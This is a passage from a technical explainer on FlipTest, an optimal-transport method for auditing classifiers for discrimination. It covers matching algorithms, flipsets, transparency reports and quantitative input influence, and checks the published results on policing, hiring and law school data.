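This takes a number of steps proportional to $n^3$ and requires storing all $n^2$ costs. With 10,000 people in each group, that means roughly a trillion steps and 100 million stored costs. A linear program minimises the same total but allows fractional pairings. According to *Numerical Methods for Large-Scale Optimal Transport* (2022), the best known bound on its running time grows roughly as $n^{2.5}$. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) describes two other exact techniques, network simplex and shortest-path algorithms, as often preferable to extensions of the Hungarian method.

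The other limitation is that an exact map is only a list of pairs, which a faster computer would not change. The list has no counterpart for a woman who applies next week. The definition of the map does not restrict its values outside the sample, so any man could be her counterpart. The auditor could add her to the sample and solve the problem again, but this might change the counterparts of women already in it.

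De Lara and colleagues address this with a software routine that extends the exact solution to new people. They demonstrate it on body measurements from 260 women and 247 men. For Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, the map gives a female counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. Changing only Bob's sex would have given a woman of 190 cm and 80 kg, who would be very unusual. On the law school data, using 800 students from each group, the extended map gave poor counterparts for students with unusual records, probably because there were few similar students to learn from.

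The body measurements also show that preserving each person's height rank and weight rank separately produces combinations of height and weight that are not representative of women. Optimal transport avoids this by matching people on all their features together.

### Groups of different sizes

One-to-one pairing requires groups of equal size, which are rare in real data. Discarding people from the larger group would work but waste data. The usual solution, due to the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, is to allow one person's weight to be split among several counterparts. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes this as moving from deterministic to probabilistic transport.

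Suppose two women score 50 and 70, and three men score 50, 60 and 70. Each woman has a weight of 1/2 and each man can receive 1/3, so both groups add up to 1. The optimal matching minimizes the total squared difference in scores, weighted by the amount sent. The woman who scored 50 sends 1/3 to the man with the same score and her remaining 1/6 to the man who scored 60. The woman who scored 70 likewise sends 1/3 to the man who scored 70 and 1/6 to the man who scored 60. Two thirds of each woman's weight therefore goes to the man with her score, and one third goes to the man who scored 60.

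In general, the auditor looks for a table of weights $P_{ij}\geq 0$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c(x_i,x'_j),$$

where each of the $n$ rows adds up to $1/n$ and each of the $m$ columns to $1/m$. This is a linear program, and there is always an optimal solution with at most $n+m-1$ non-zero weights. For the 260 women and 247 men with body measurements, at most 506 of the 64,220 possible pairs need any weight, so most people have only one or two counterparts.

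The flip test then needs a rule for a woman whose counterparts get different decisions. Black and colleagues suggest a randomised map, which draws one counterpart at random according to the weights. In the example, the first woman would have a one-in-three chance of being matched with the man who scored 60. An auditor could instead average the counterparts into a single profile, but that profile may not resemble any real person, especially if the counterparts differ in a yes-or-no feature such as gang membership.

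### A network that generates counterparts

Black and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using an approximate map in all their audits. They trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks with opposing goals. The generator $G$ takes a woman's features and outputs the features of a man. The critic $D$ takes a profile and outputs a score. Training adjusts the critic to reduce

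$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'\in S'}D(x')-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S}D(G(x)),$$

so real men receive low scores and generated men high ones. It also adjusts the generator to reduce

$$L_G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S}D(G(x))+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{x\in S}c(x,G(x)).$$

The first term is the average critic score, which falls as the generated men become harder to distinguish from real ones. The second is the average cost multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it falls as each generated man becomes more similar to the woman he came from. Without the second term, the generator could turn the least experienced woman into the most experienced man, as long as the generated men as a group resembled the real ones. With a very large $\lambda$, it would return each woman almost unchanged. Black and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.00005 and 0.0005, depending on the data.

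The paper's Proposition 1 connects this loss to optimal transport. Consider only generators that map the $n$ women in the sample one-to-one onto the $n$ men. These generators all produce the same set of men, so they have the same average critic score and can differ only in the second term. If $\lambda>0$, the one with the lowest loss therefore has the lowest average cost, which makes it an optimal transport map.

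Black and colleagues acknowledge that a trained generator never reproduces the men exactly, so it can lower its loss by making the generated men slightly less realistic and more similar to the women. The proposition therefore explains the design but does not guarantee that the network finds the optimal map. However, the generator gives the auditor a function that works for groups of different sizes and for people outside the sample.

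### Stability under resampling

Black and colleagues also argue that the approximate map is better than the exact one because it depends less on who is in the sample. To test this, they drew two samples of 500 points from the same normal distribution, so an ideal map would leave every point where it was. They kept one point $x$ fixed, redrew all the others 100 times, and recorded where each method sent $x$.

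They first placed $x$ one standard deviation above the mean in every feature. The network mapped it, on average, to roughly the same place, which is correct. The exact map moved it toward the mean, and moved it further as they added features. They then placed $x$ at the centre and measured how much its counterpart varied. It varied far less with the network than with the exact map, and somewhat less than with another approximate method by Vivien Seguy and colleagues. The differences persisted when the features were correlated.

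Black and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, because the exact map must send each point to one of the observed points. With many features, 500 points are sparse, and even the best available partner may be far away. More of the possible partners lie toward the centre than away from it, which probably explains the pull toward the mean. In an audit, a woman with an unusual record could therefore get a more ordinary man as her counterpart, and a different man if the auditor drew another sample.

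The experiment favours the network in one respect, because the correct answer was to leave every point unchanged and the cost term in the generator's loss pushes it toward doing that. Groups that really differ are a harder test, since the same term could make the generator change people too little. Black and colleagues present the comparison as an argument for approximation rather than a comprehensive evaluation.

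### Checking the fit

Black and colleagues checked the network in four ways on the data used in their audits. The first compares the generated people with the real target group, one feature at a time. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below any value. In the hiring data, the gap was about 0.07 for both experience and hair length. In the Chicago arrest records used for the policing audit, it was 0.054 for age and 0.025 for drug arrests, but 0.142 for the trend in recent criminal activity.

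Each feature can have the right distribution even when the features are combined wrongly. For example, the most experienced generated men might have hair like that of the least experienced real men. The second check therefore fits a linear regression that predicts each feature of the real target group from the others, then compares its errors on real and generated people. Most differences were small, but they were larger for the law school entrance score and some features in the smaller policing samples.

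The third check compares the network's average cost with that of an exact map computed on a sample of 2,000 people. The two were close on the hiring data, at 2.09 for the network and 2.19 for the exact map. In the main policing comparison they were 1.64 and 2.04. No true map between the two groups can have a lower cost than the optimal one, so the network's 20% lower cost may mean that it didn't move people all the way to the target group's distribution, as the poor fit for criminal activity suggests. Part of the gap could also arise because the exact map was limited to matches within the sample and may overstate the true cost.

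As a final check, Black and colleagues trained a second network in the opposite direction. Exact maps in the two directions are inverses, so every flip from women to men should reappear as a flip from men to women. In the hiring data, with 10,000 people of each sex, the counts for the two kinds of flip were 715 and 1,215 in one direction and 774 and 1,075 in the other. For people the Chicago data classed as truly high risk, the counts were 216 and 102 in one direction and 0 and 190 in the other. Black and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the small number of white people in that comparison, fewer than 700. An auditor should not rely on a network trained on a group that small.

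### A control run

None of these checks measures how many flips the method produces by mistake. To estimate that, Black and colleagues built a classifier that could not discriminate. They created two groups with six features. The first three had the same distribution in both groups, while the other three had a mean of 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The classifier used only the first three, so it had no information about group membership. A perfect map between the full populations would change only the last three features, so it would produce no flips.

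To make the task difficult, they gave the training examples random labels and fitted a flexible classifier, which produced a very irregular boundary between the two outputs. With such a boundary, even a small error in a counterpart's features can change the decision.

On 10,000 test points, the network moved the three matching features by under 0.01 on average and the others by about 2, as it should. Even so, the output changed from 1 to 0 for 167 people and from 0 to 1 for 148, about 3% in total, although no discrimination was possible.

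An auditor can use these 315 flips as a rough baseline. If an audit finds flips for 3% of people, in roughly equal numbers in both directions, it has found no more than this control did. A clear imbalance is harder to explain by the same kind of error, since the control's 167 and 148 flips differ by about as much as chance would produce. But the 3% comes from one artificial data set with simple bell-shaped features, and the error could be larger where the network fits poorly. Auditors can repeat the control on their own data by randomly splitting one group in half and mapping one half to the other, although this also favours a network that changes little.

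### Software and faster solvers

An auditor today has more options than Black and colleagues had in 2020. The free library Python Optimal Transport, which De Lara and colleagues used, computes exact maps, including those that split people's weights, and can extend them to new people. De Lara and colleagues estimate that computing an exact map between groups of $n$ and $m$ people takes on the order of $(n+m)nm\log(n+m)$ operations. For the 41,560 Black and 16,465 white people in the Chicago data, the table of pairwise costs alone would have 684 million entries.

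The most common shortcut is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which changes the objective to slightly favor spreading each person's weight more widely. This makes the problem much faster to solve, and the running time grows roughly as the square of the group size. However, it gives each woman some weight on almost every man. De Lara and colleagues avoided the method because the resulting table takes too much memory. It also makes a flip test's comparisons less clear, since a woman no longer has one or two identifiable counterparts.

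Halmos, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Refinement*, review other ways to handle large data sets. Solving the problem in small random batches introduces bias, because the best partner within a batch may be a poor match in the full data set. Neural methods, a broad family that includes FlipTest's generator, can fail to recover the correct map. Their own algorithm divides both groups into clusters, placing each person and their optimal counterpart in corresponding clusters, and then divides each cluster again until only pairs remain. Its memory use grows in proportion to $n$ and its running time only slightly faster, and they ran it on more than a million points. The final matching is guaranteed to be optimal only if the algorithm solves every division optimally.

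Such solvers make one-to-one matching practical for large audits, at least between groups of equal size. The exact map should also become more stable as the samples grow, because it approaches the map between the full populations, provided that this map is unique. With many features, the improvement may be slow. The solvers return only a list of pairs, so an auditor who wants counterparts for future applicants needs a way to extend the matching to them.

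AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit originally developed by IBM, includes an optimal transport metric that is easy to confuse with FlipTest. It compares the true outcomes with the classifier's predictions within each group and returns the optimal transport distance between the two distributions. If 30% of women repay their loans late and the classifier predicts late payment for 30% of women, the distance is zero, even if it picks the wrong women. The metric compares one-dimensional distributions and does not use people's other features. It gives an auditor one number for each group, but no counterparts and no list of people whose decisions would change.

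## Flipsets and transparency reports

Once everyone in a group has a counterpart, the auditor can count the pairs whose decisions differ and look at the people in them, who may be experiencing discrimination. The differences between the members of each pair give a first idea of why their decisions differ.

### The two parts of a flipset

Let $S$ be one group, for example the women in a sample, and let $G(x)$ be the counterpart of woman $x$. Black and colleagues define the flipset of a classifier $h$ as the people in $S$ whose output differs from their counterpart's:

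$$F(h,G)=\{x\in S : h(x)\neq h(G(x))\}.$$

The positive flipset contains the people who get 1 while their counterpart gets 0, and the negative flipset contains those who get 0 while their counterpart gets 1:

$$F^+(h,G)=\{x\in S : h(x)>h(G(x))\},\qquad F^-(h,G)=\{x\in S : h(x)<h(G(x))\}.$$

If the classifier takes the protected attribute as an input, the auditor submits each woman as a woman and her counterpart as a man. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, use "flipset" differently, to mean a list of changes that would get one rejected person approved.

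"Positive" and "negative" refer to the classifier's output, not to who is better off. If 1 means "hire", the women who may have suffered discrimination are in the negative flipset. In Black and colleagues' policing audit, 1 means "high risk", so the black people who may have suffered discrimination are in the positive flipset. The labels also depend on the direction of the map. If the classifier hires a woman and rejects her counterpart, she is in the positive flipset of the map from women to men, and he is in the negative flipset of the reverse map. It is safest to describe both flipsets in words before interpreting the counts.

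### Net flips equal the gap in rates

Suppose the two groups have the same size and the matching is exact and one-to-one. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which both people get 1. The positive flipset consists of the women who get 1, minus those whose counterpart also gets 1:

$$|F^+|=\#\{x\in S : h(x)=1\}-b.$$

The negative flipset consists of the women whose counterpart gets 1, minus those who get 1 themselves. Each man in the other group $S'$ is the counterpart of exactly one woman, so the number of counterparts who get 1 is the number of men who get 1:

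$$|F^-|=\#\{x'\in S' : h(x')=1\}-b.$$

Subtracting removes $b$:

$$|F^+|-|F^-|=\#\{x\in S : h(x)=1\}-\#\{x'\in S' : h(x')=1\}.$$

The two parts therefore have equal size if and only if the classifier gives 1 to equal numbers of women and men, which is demographic parity on the sample (Proposition 2 of the FlipTest paper). The last equation also gives the size of any imbalance. If the classifier hires 40 more men than women, the negative flipset has 40 more members than the positive one.

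The proof doesn't assume that the pairing is optimal, so the result holds for any one-to-one pairing, even a random one. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes, 2021) proves the same equation for whole populations, with shares in place of counts. This version requires a map that turns the first group's distribution exactly into the second's.

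A generator trained as in FlipTest meets that requirement only approximately. In the hiring data, the network's 1,215 positive and 715 negative flips imply a gap of 5 percentage points between the hiring rates of women and men. The actual gap was 3 points (30% for women and 27% for men), so the generated men were hired slightly less often than the real ones. An auditor can always compute this mismatch, and it is a useful check because it measures the generator's error in terms of decisions. De Lara and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the flipset shares computed with their own extension of the exact map approach their true values as the samples grow.

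### The same gap, a different woman

The eight applicants from the discussion of matching show what the equation leaves open. The women scored 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the men scored 50, 60, 70 and 80. Suppose the employer hires everyone who scored at least 60, which is two women and three men.

Pairing by rank gives each woman a male counterpart who scored 10 points more. The woman who scored 50 is rejected while her counterpart, who scored 60, is hired, so she is the only member of the negative flipset. If we pair equal scores first, her counterpart is a man who also scored 50, and both are rejected. The negative flipset then contains the woman who scored 40 instead, because she is rejected while her counterpart, who scored 80, is hired. The positive flipset is empty under both pairings.

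Some pairings produce more flips. If the women who scored 40, 50, 60 and 70 have counterparts who scored 60, 70, 50 and 80, the negative flipset contains two women and the positive flipset contains one. The net count is still one woman in the negative direction because the hiring rates fix that number, but the matching determines which women the auditor identifies as possible victims.

With nearest-neighbour matching, flips no longer have to reflect the difference in hiring rates. The man who scored 50 is the closest match for both the woman who scored 40 and the woman who scored 50. The other two women have counterparts with their own scores. The man who scored 80 is nobody's counterpart, so nobody flips even though the employer hires more men than women. An auditor who matches this way, as in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, should report the hiring rates separately.

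The flipset also depends on the cutoff. Under the rank pairing, raising the cutoff to 80 would flag the woman who scored 70 instead of the one who scored 50. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) avoids choosing a cutoff by comparing the groups' distributions of scores. It splits the total difference into a part that favours one group and a part that favours the other, then attributes each part to individual features. However, it doesn't give the auditor a list of people whose decisions differ from those of similar people.

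### Matching people with the same true outcome

An auditor may want to compare only people who deserve the same decision. Black and colleagues do this by splitting the data by true outcome $y$ and building a separate map for each part. The proof above then applies within each part. Among people with $y=1$, the positive and negative flipsets have equal size if and only if the two groups have equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues call this condition equal opportunity, and it is half of equalized odds. If the flipsets also have equal size among people with $y=0$, the classifier satisfies equalized odds on the sample.

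This can change the result. Suppose the applicants who scored at least 60 are exactly those who would do the job well, so the employer's rule hires all of them and rejects everyone else. Matching all women with all men still puts one woman in the negative flipset. Matching within true outcomes produces no flips under any pairing, because everyone with the same outcome gets the same decision. The first comparison leaves the difference in ability between the groups open to investigation, while the second takes it as given.

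The second comparison depends on how well the true outcomes are recorded. As *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* points out, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so past decisions affect which outcomes anyone can observe. In a hiring data set, the "true outcome" may even be an employer's past decision. Matching people who share such a label would hide any discrimination already in the labels.

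### Flips with equal hiring rates

Under demographic parity, the two parts of the flipset are the same size, but they need not be empty. For example, a hypothetical employer could add an applicant's years of experience to their hair length in inches and hire anyone with a total of at least 10. This rule is a simplified version of the one Lipton and colleagues obtained by training for equal hiring rates.

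| Applicant | Experience | Hair length | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (woman) | 2 | 9 | 11 | Hired |
| B (woman) | 7 | 2 | 9 | Rejected |
| C (man) | 4 | 3 | 7 | Rejected |
| D (man) | 9 | 1 | 10 | Hired |

The employer hires one woman and one man, so demographic parity holds. The squared L1 distance is $(2+6)^2=64$ between A and C and $(2+1)^2=9$ between B and D, for a total of 73. Pairing A with D and B with C gives a total of $15^2+4^2=241$. Under the pairing with the smaller total, A is in the positive flipset because the employer hires her and rejects C. B is in the negative flipset because the employer rejects her and hires D. Both women in the sample flip, one in each direction, so the net count is zero.

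The pairing that is less similar overall has no flips, because it matches the two people who were hired with each other and the two who were rejected with each other. A pairing without flips always exists under demographic parity. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Fairness Through Matching*: for every model that treats two groups equally on average, there is a matching of the groups in which matched people get the same prediction. Under demographic parity, a flip therefore depends on who is judged comparable as well as on the classifier. Here it is easy to defend rejecting the pairing without flips, because it compares A, who has two years of experience, with D, who has nine.

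Kim and colleagues also use the result in reverse, choosing a matching first and then training a model to give matched people similar predictions, which also brings the group rates closer together. They warn that a carelessly chosen matching can produce a model that satisfies group fairness but is unreasonable, and they recommend maps based on optimal transport. For a yes-or-no output, they limit the share of people in the flipset during training.

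An auditor can judge whether a balanced flipset is worryingly large by comparing it with what random pairing would produce. Suppose a classifier hires 300 out of 1,000 women and 300 out of 1,000 men. Each part of the flipset can then have anywhere from 0 to 300 members, and random pairing would put about $1{,}000\times 0.3\times 0.7=210$ women in each. If the actual number is close to 210, people whom the cost function treats as similar get the same decision hardly more often than people paired at random. If each part has 30 members, the flipset contains 6% of the women, which is still twice the rate in Black and colleagues' control run.

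### The transparency report

The second half of the analysis looks at how flipset members differ from their counterparts. For each part of the flipset, written $F^\star$ with $\star$ standing for $+$ or $-$, Black and colleagues compute two vectors with one entry per feature:

$$\text{mean difference}=\frac{1}{|F^\star|}\sum_{x\in F^\star}\big(x-G(x)\big),$$

$$\text{mean sign}=\frac{1}{|F^\star|}\sum_{x\in F^\star}\operatorname{sign}\big(x-G(x)\big).$$

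The sign is 1 if the person has more of a feature than their counterpart, −1 if they have less, and 0 if they have the same amount. The transparency report ranks the features twice, once for each vector, by the absolute value of the vector's entries.

In the four-applicant example, each part has one member, so the averages are just her own values:

| Flipset | Measure | Experience | Hair length |
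|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (A) | Mean difference | −2 | 6 |
| Positive (A) | Mean sign | −1 | 1 |
| Negative (B) | Mean difference | −2 | 1 |
| Negative (B) | Mean sign | −1 | 1 |

In the positive flipset, hair length has the larger mean difference. A got the job over C despite having two years less experience, and her hair is six inches longer. In the negative flipset, experience has the larger mean difference, since B has two years less experience than D and hair only an inch longer. The signs are tied in both cases because each flipset contains only one person, which is too few to show whether a difference is consistent.

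With more people, the two rankings can differ. Suppose a flipset has ten members, nine of whom have one arrest fewer than their counterparts, while the tenth has 19 more. The mean difference is $(-9+19)/10=1$, so flipset members have more arrests on average. The mean sign is $(-9+1)/10=-0.8$, which is negative because most of them have fewer.

Each measure has a weakness that the other lacks. The mean difference depends on the units, so measuring hair length in centimetres instead of inches would multiply its entry by about 2.5 and could move it up the ranking. The mean sign does not depend on units, but it counts a tiny difference as much as a large one. If an inaccurate generator shifts everyone's age by a few days in the same direction, age can get a mean sign of 1. A feature that ranks high on both lists is a better lead than one that tops only one.

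### Comparing the flipset with the rest of the group

The transparency report compares flipset members with their counterparts. To find which subgroup is affected, the auditor compares flipset members with other members of their own group. Black and colleagues draw two histograms of each feature on the same axes, one for the flipset and one for, say, all women. If the women in the negative flipset have much shorter hair than women in general, the classifier may be disadvantaging short-haired women. Unlike some other tests of subgroup fairness, this comparison does not require the auditor to name the subgroup in advance.

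Using all women as the reference group can mislead, because everyone in the negative flipset got a 0 and so its members will tend to have whatever features lead to a 0. If a classifier hired on experience alone and counterparts were assigned at random, the negative flipset would be a random sample of the rejected women, and its histogram would still lean towards low experience. Comparing flipset members with women who got the same decision but did not flip would remove this effect.

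Histograms of single features can also miss combinations. If half the flipset has short hair and half has little experience, the histograms cannot show whether these are the same women. A scatter plot would show this for two features, but with eight, as in the policing data, the auditor has many pairs to check.

### Association and cause

A feature can top the transparency report even though the classifier ignores it. De Lara and colleagues construct an example with two features. Both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, but the second group's average is 4 higher on the first feature and 2 higher on the second. The optimal map therefore adds 4 to everyone's first feature and 2 to their second. The classifier outputs 1 for anyone whose second feature is above zero and never uses the first.

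Everyone in the first group whose second feature is between −2 and 0 is in the negative flipset, and the positive flipset is empty. The mean difference is −4 for the first feature and −2 for the second, so the report ranks the first feature highest, even though it is irrelevant. These values are the differences between the groups, which are the same for flipset members as for everyone else.

De Lara and colleagues propose subtracting a "reference vector", the average of $x-G(x)$ over the whole group. With an exact map, this equals the difference between the two groups' averages, whatever the pairing. In their example, the subtraction leaves zero for both features. An auditor would correctly conclude that the report contains no information about the rule, but couldn't tell from it that the second feature matters.

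The same happens with the four applicants. The women average 4.5 years of experience and 5.5 inches of hair, and the men 6.5 years and 2 inches, so the reference vector is −2 for experience and 3.5 for hair. Subtracting it leaves 0 and 2.5 for A, and 0 and −2.5 for B. The experience values become zero, although the rule gives experience as much weight as hair. The corrected report is better at preventing false leads than at finding causes, and a zero does not show that a feature played no part in the decisions. De Lara and colleagues also suggest computing the report only if the two parts of the flipset differ in size. An auditor who followed that advice would not compute a report for this employer, because the two parts of its flipset are the same size.

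To find out which feature is responsible, Black and colleagues suggest a follow-up with quantitative input influence, or QII. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, developed it to separate features that a classifier uses from those that merely correlate with its output. The auditor picks a quantity $Q$, such as the share of women hired, and replaces everyone's value of feature $i$ with one drawn at random from the population. All other features stay as they were. The influence of the feature is the resulting change:

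$$\iota(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i),$$

where $X$ stands for the original records and $X_{-i}U_i$ for the records with feature $i$ randomised.

Their example is a moving company whose hiring program takes each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. The two are correlated with each other and with being hired. If randomising sex does not change the share of women hired but randomising lifting ability does, the program relies on lifting ability.

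Datta and colleagues used census data to test the difference between association and influence, training classifiers to predict income with and without sex as an input. For logistic regression, removing sex barely changed its correlation with the output (0.218 to 0.215), but the influence of sex fell from 0.036 to zero. They also measured how much inputs influenced the gap between men and women, which helps to identify proxies. In one income classifier, marital status influenced that gap more than sex did.

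For a flipped pair, an auditor can replace one person's values with the other's instead of with random ones, a variant that Datta and colleagues suggest for comparing two individuals. If A had C's experience, her total would be 13 and she would still be hired. With C's hair length, her total would be 5 and she would be rejected, so her longer hair explains why she was hired and he was not. B would be hired with D's experience, for a total of 11, but rejected with D's hair length, for a total of 8. In De Lara and colleagues' example, the same swaps would show that only the second feature matters.

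If a classifier requires applicants to be both old and rich, changing either feature alone will not help someone who is young and poor. For more than half of the 19,537 people in the census data, no single feature influenced the result. Datta and colleagues therefore also randomise several features together. They then average how much each feature adds across many such sets, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players.

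QII uses the kind of unrealistic inputs that FlipTest avoids, since a record that combines A's hair with C's experience may not resemble any real applicant. Black and colleagues still recommend it as a second step. They describe such follow-ups as more demanding and as drawing on white-box information, but QII needs only black-box access and a data set. When Datta and colleagues timed QII in 2016, a group-level analysis with 37,000 samples took less than a second for three of the four types of classifier and about four minutes for the slowest.

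## What the test found in policing, hiring and law school data

Black and colleagues ran the flip test on four data sets. Two describe real people on a Chicago police list and real law school applicants. The other two contain artificial job applicants and artificial people with arrest records. The researchers knew how each classifier worked, so they could check whether the flipset and the transparency report led to the right conclusion. The appendices to their December 2019 manuscript give the sizes of most groups and the results of running most of the maps in reverse. Readers can use these to check many of the figures against each other, and some don't agree.

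### A police risk score with a planted bias

Chicago's Strategic Subject List gave people a score from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. Black and colleagues used eight of the features behind this score. Three were age at the last arrest, gang affiliation and trend in recent criminal activity. The other five were counts of arrests for violent offences, arrests for narcotics, arrests for unlawful use of a weapon, times as the victim of a shooting, and times as the victim of an assault.

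Earlier research had found no significant bias in models trained on these data, so they wrote a biased rule of their own. It classes a person as high risk if

$$-53\cdot\text{age}+25\cdot\text{narcotics arrests}>65,$$

with both features measured in standard deviations from the mean. Someone of average age counts as high risk only with narcotics arrests 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, but for someone one standard deviation younger, about 0.5 is enough. In these data, narcotics arrests correlate with being black ($r=0.12$), and they are arguably a worse guide to violence than arrests for violent offences.

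The network gave each of the 41,560 black people in the sample a white counterpart. The rule classed 3,683 of the black people as high risk, and 1,290 of these had a low-risk counterpart. Only 4 of the other 37,877 had a high-risk counterpart.

Black and colleagues cite both the size of the flipset and its imbalance as signs of discrimination, but the imbalance is much stronger evidence. The 1,294 flips are about 3% of 41,560, the same share as in the control run. The flipset is large only relative to the people the rule classed as high risk, 35% of whom flipped. But nearly all the flips go in one direction, while the control's flips split almost evenly between the two directions.

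The flips slightly understate the disparity. In a June 2019 draft, Black and colleagues report that the rule classed 9% of the black people and 5% of the white people as high risk, a gap of about 4 percentage points. The net flips are only 3.1% of the black group, probably because the network made the white counterparts too similar to the black people it generated them from.

Narcotics arrests top both rankings in the transparency report. According to the draft, people in the positive flipset averaged 1.32 standard deviations more narcotics arrests than their counterparts, and the mean sign was 0.99, so almost everyone in the flipset had more. The rule is a weighted sum, so this difference adds $25\times 1.32=33$ points to the average score. The age difference is only 0.01 standard deviations and adds about half a point, so the report has identified the right feature.

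The rest of the report is less informative. Gang affiliation has the second-largest mean difference, at 0.71, although the rule doesn't use it. Age ranks near the bottom of both lists because the counterparts are about the same age, even though its weight is twice that of narcotics arrests. The histograms do show that age matters, since the flipset is younger than the black group as a whole.

De Lara and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts the average difference between the groups, which would leave the main finding intact. With groups of these sizes, a correlation of 0.12 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations in narcotics arrests. Subtracting that from 1.32 leaves about 1.05.

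Black and colleagues also tried a rule with three proxies. It gave age a weight of 50 and the proxies (narcotics arrests, shootings suffered and assaults suffered) a weight of 20 each. Under this rule, 1,968 high-risk black people had low-risk counterparts, and nobody flipped the other way. The three proxies had the largest mean differences, but the trend in recent criminal activity, which the rule ignores, had the largest mean sign (−0.54). Its mean difference was only −0.09, and it was the feature that the network reproduced worst, so a small but consistent error in the generated profiles may explain its large mean sign.

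The manuscript also lists 3,683 high-risk black people for this rule. Both thresholds were set to flag about the same share of people, but two rules with different weights are unlikely to flag exactly the same number of black people. One of the totals may be a copying error.

### People with the same official risk

The next two runs compare only people with the same "true" outcome. Black and colleagues count a person as truly high risk if the city's score exceeded 345, which was the case for about 10% of people. The "true" outcome is therefore another algorithm's output, which nobody checked against actual shootings. By this standard, 13% of the black people and 4% of the white people were high risk.

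Comparing people within official risk levels therefore assumes that the city's list is correct, which there is reason to doubt. The *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained the database in 2017 and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were black men, some of whom had no violent criminal record (The Markup, 2021). Black and colleagues tested a rule they wrote themselves and did not audit the city's list.

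Among people with an official rating of low risk, the rule classed 499 black people as high risk but their counterparts as low risk, and nobody flipped the other way. Narcotics arrests again topped both rankings. Among people with an official rating of high risk, 216 black people flipped from high risk to low and 102 from low to high. Together the two runs produced just over half as many flips from high risk to low as the comparison of everybody, so some of the original disparity was probably associated with differences in the official score.

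According to the manuscript, the rule classed 5,002 officially low-risk black people as high risk. That total cannot be right if these runs used the same rule and the same people, because the rule classed only 3,683 black people as high risk altogether. Of those, 1,568 were officially high risk, which leaves 2,115 who were wrongly flagged. The 499 flips would then be 24% of the black people wrongly flagged, not the 10% calculated from the printed total.

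The 102 flips in the opposite direction result from how optimal transport works. The officially high-risk white people were all quite young, while the ages of the black people in this comparison varied more. A map that turns one group into the other must pair some older black people with younger white people. The rule depends heavily on age, so it classed these younger counterparts as high risk. All 102 black people in the negative flipset were older than their counterparts, by 0.79 standard deviations on average, with no difference in narcotics arrests.

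Age was therefore the only feature that could have caused these flips, and it has the highest mean sign. But it ranks fourth by mean difference, behind weapons arrests (3.10), assaults suffered (2.04) and gang affiliation (1.68), none of which the rule uses. An auditor who relied only on that ranking would have started with three features that could not have caused the flips. Black and colleagues call this result borderline, because the 102 people are only about 3% of the officially high-risk black people whom the rule classed as low risk. They suggest asking an expert whether such heavy reliance on age is justified.

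### A hiring rule with similar hiring rates

The hiring experiment uses Lipton and colleagues' artificial data on work experience and hair length. Black and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a method meant to equalise hiring rates, and the classifier hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. For 1,215 of the 10,000 women in the test, it hired the woman and rejected her male counterpart. For 715, it did the opposite.

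In total, 19% of the women got a different decision from the man the network matched them with, compared with 3% in the control run. Random pairing would have produced more flips, about 2,190 of the first kind and 1,890 of the second, so people with similar experience and hair got the same decision more often than chance would explain.

An appendix table lists the 715 women as the positive flipset and the 1,215 as the negative one. These labels are swapped, since they contradict both the definition of the flipsets and the hiring rates.

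The transparency report gives these differences between the women and their counterparts, in standard deviations. The last column applies the classifier's weights, 1.2 for experience and 1.4 for hair length.

| Women | Experience | Hair length | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, counterpart rejected (1,215) | −0.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Rejected, counterpart hired (715) | −1.3 | +0.5 | −0.9 |

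The first group got the job with less experience than the men they were compared with, because their hair was much longer. Black and colleagues conclude that the classifier may discriminate against some men, and the 1,215 rejected counterparts are plausible victims.

The case of the 715 rejected women is less clear. They had much less experience than their counterparts, and their slightly longer hair helped them, so an employer could defend every one of these rejections on this evidence alone. The harm becomes visible only when the auditor compares them with other women, who tended to have less experience and longer hair. This is consistent with Lipton and colleagues' complaint that the method penalises short-haired women to even out the hiring rates.

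### Law school applicants, matched and simulated

In the law school experiment, Black and colleagues compared matching with a causal model. They trained a classifier to predict whether an applicant would finish the first year in the top half of the class, using the applicant's LSAT score, undergraduate grade average, race and gender. They then generated white counterparts for black applicants, once with their network and once with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues, which recomputes each applicant's scores after changing the applicant's race.

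FlipTest found 835 black applicants who failed while their counterparts passed when it used the network, and 811 when it used the causal model. The positive flipset was empty both times. Both transparency reports ranked LSAT scores first and grades second, and showed no role for gender. Black and colleagues conclude that FlipTest can give "nearly identical results" without a causal model.

This agreement is a weaker test than it seems, because the classifier passed no black applicants, according to a note in the appendix. The positive flipset would therefore be empty with any choice of counterparts, since no black applicant could pass while a counterpart failed. The size of the negative flipset is just the number of counterparts who pass. The classifier also uses race directly, adding points for white applicants and subtracting them for black ones. This helps every white counterpart by the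 same amount, however the auditor constructs the rest of the profile.

The similar totals do not show that the two methods picked out the same people. The data contained 1,008 black applicants, so two unrelated flipsets of 811 and 835 would share about 670 of them by chance. The network's flipset contained applicants with higher grades and LSAT scores than the causal model's. The causal model also changed people more. Its counterparts scored 1.88 standard deviations higher on the LSAT than the flipset members, compared with 1.43 for the network's. The report prints the mean signs for LSAT scores and grades as 1.0, but the mean differences are negative, so the signs should presumably be −1.0.

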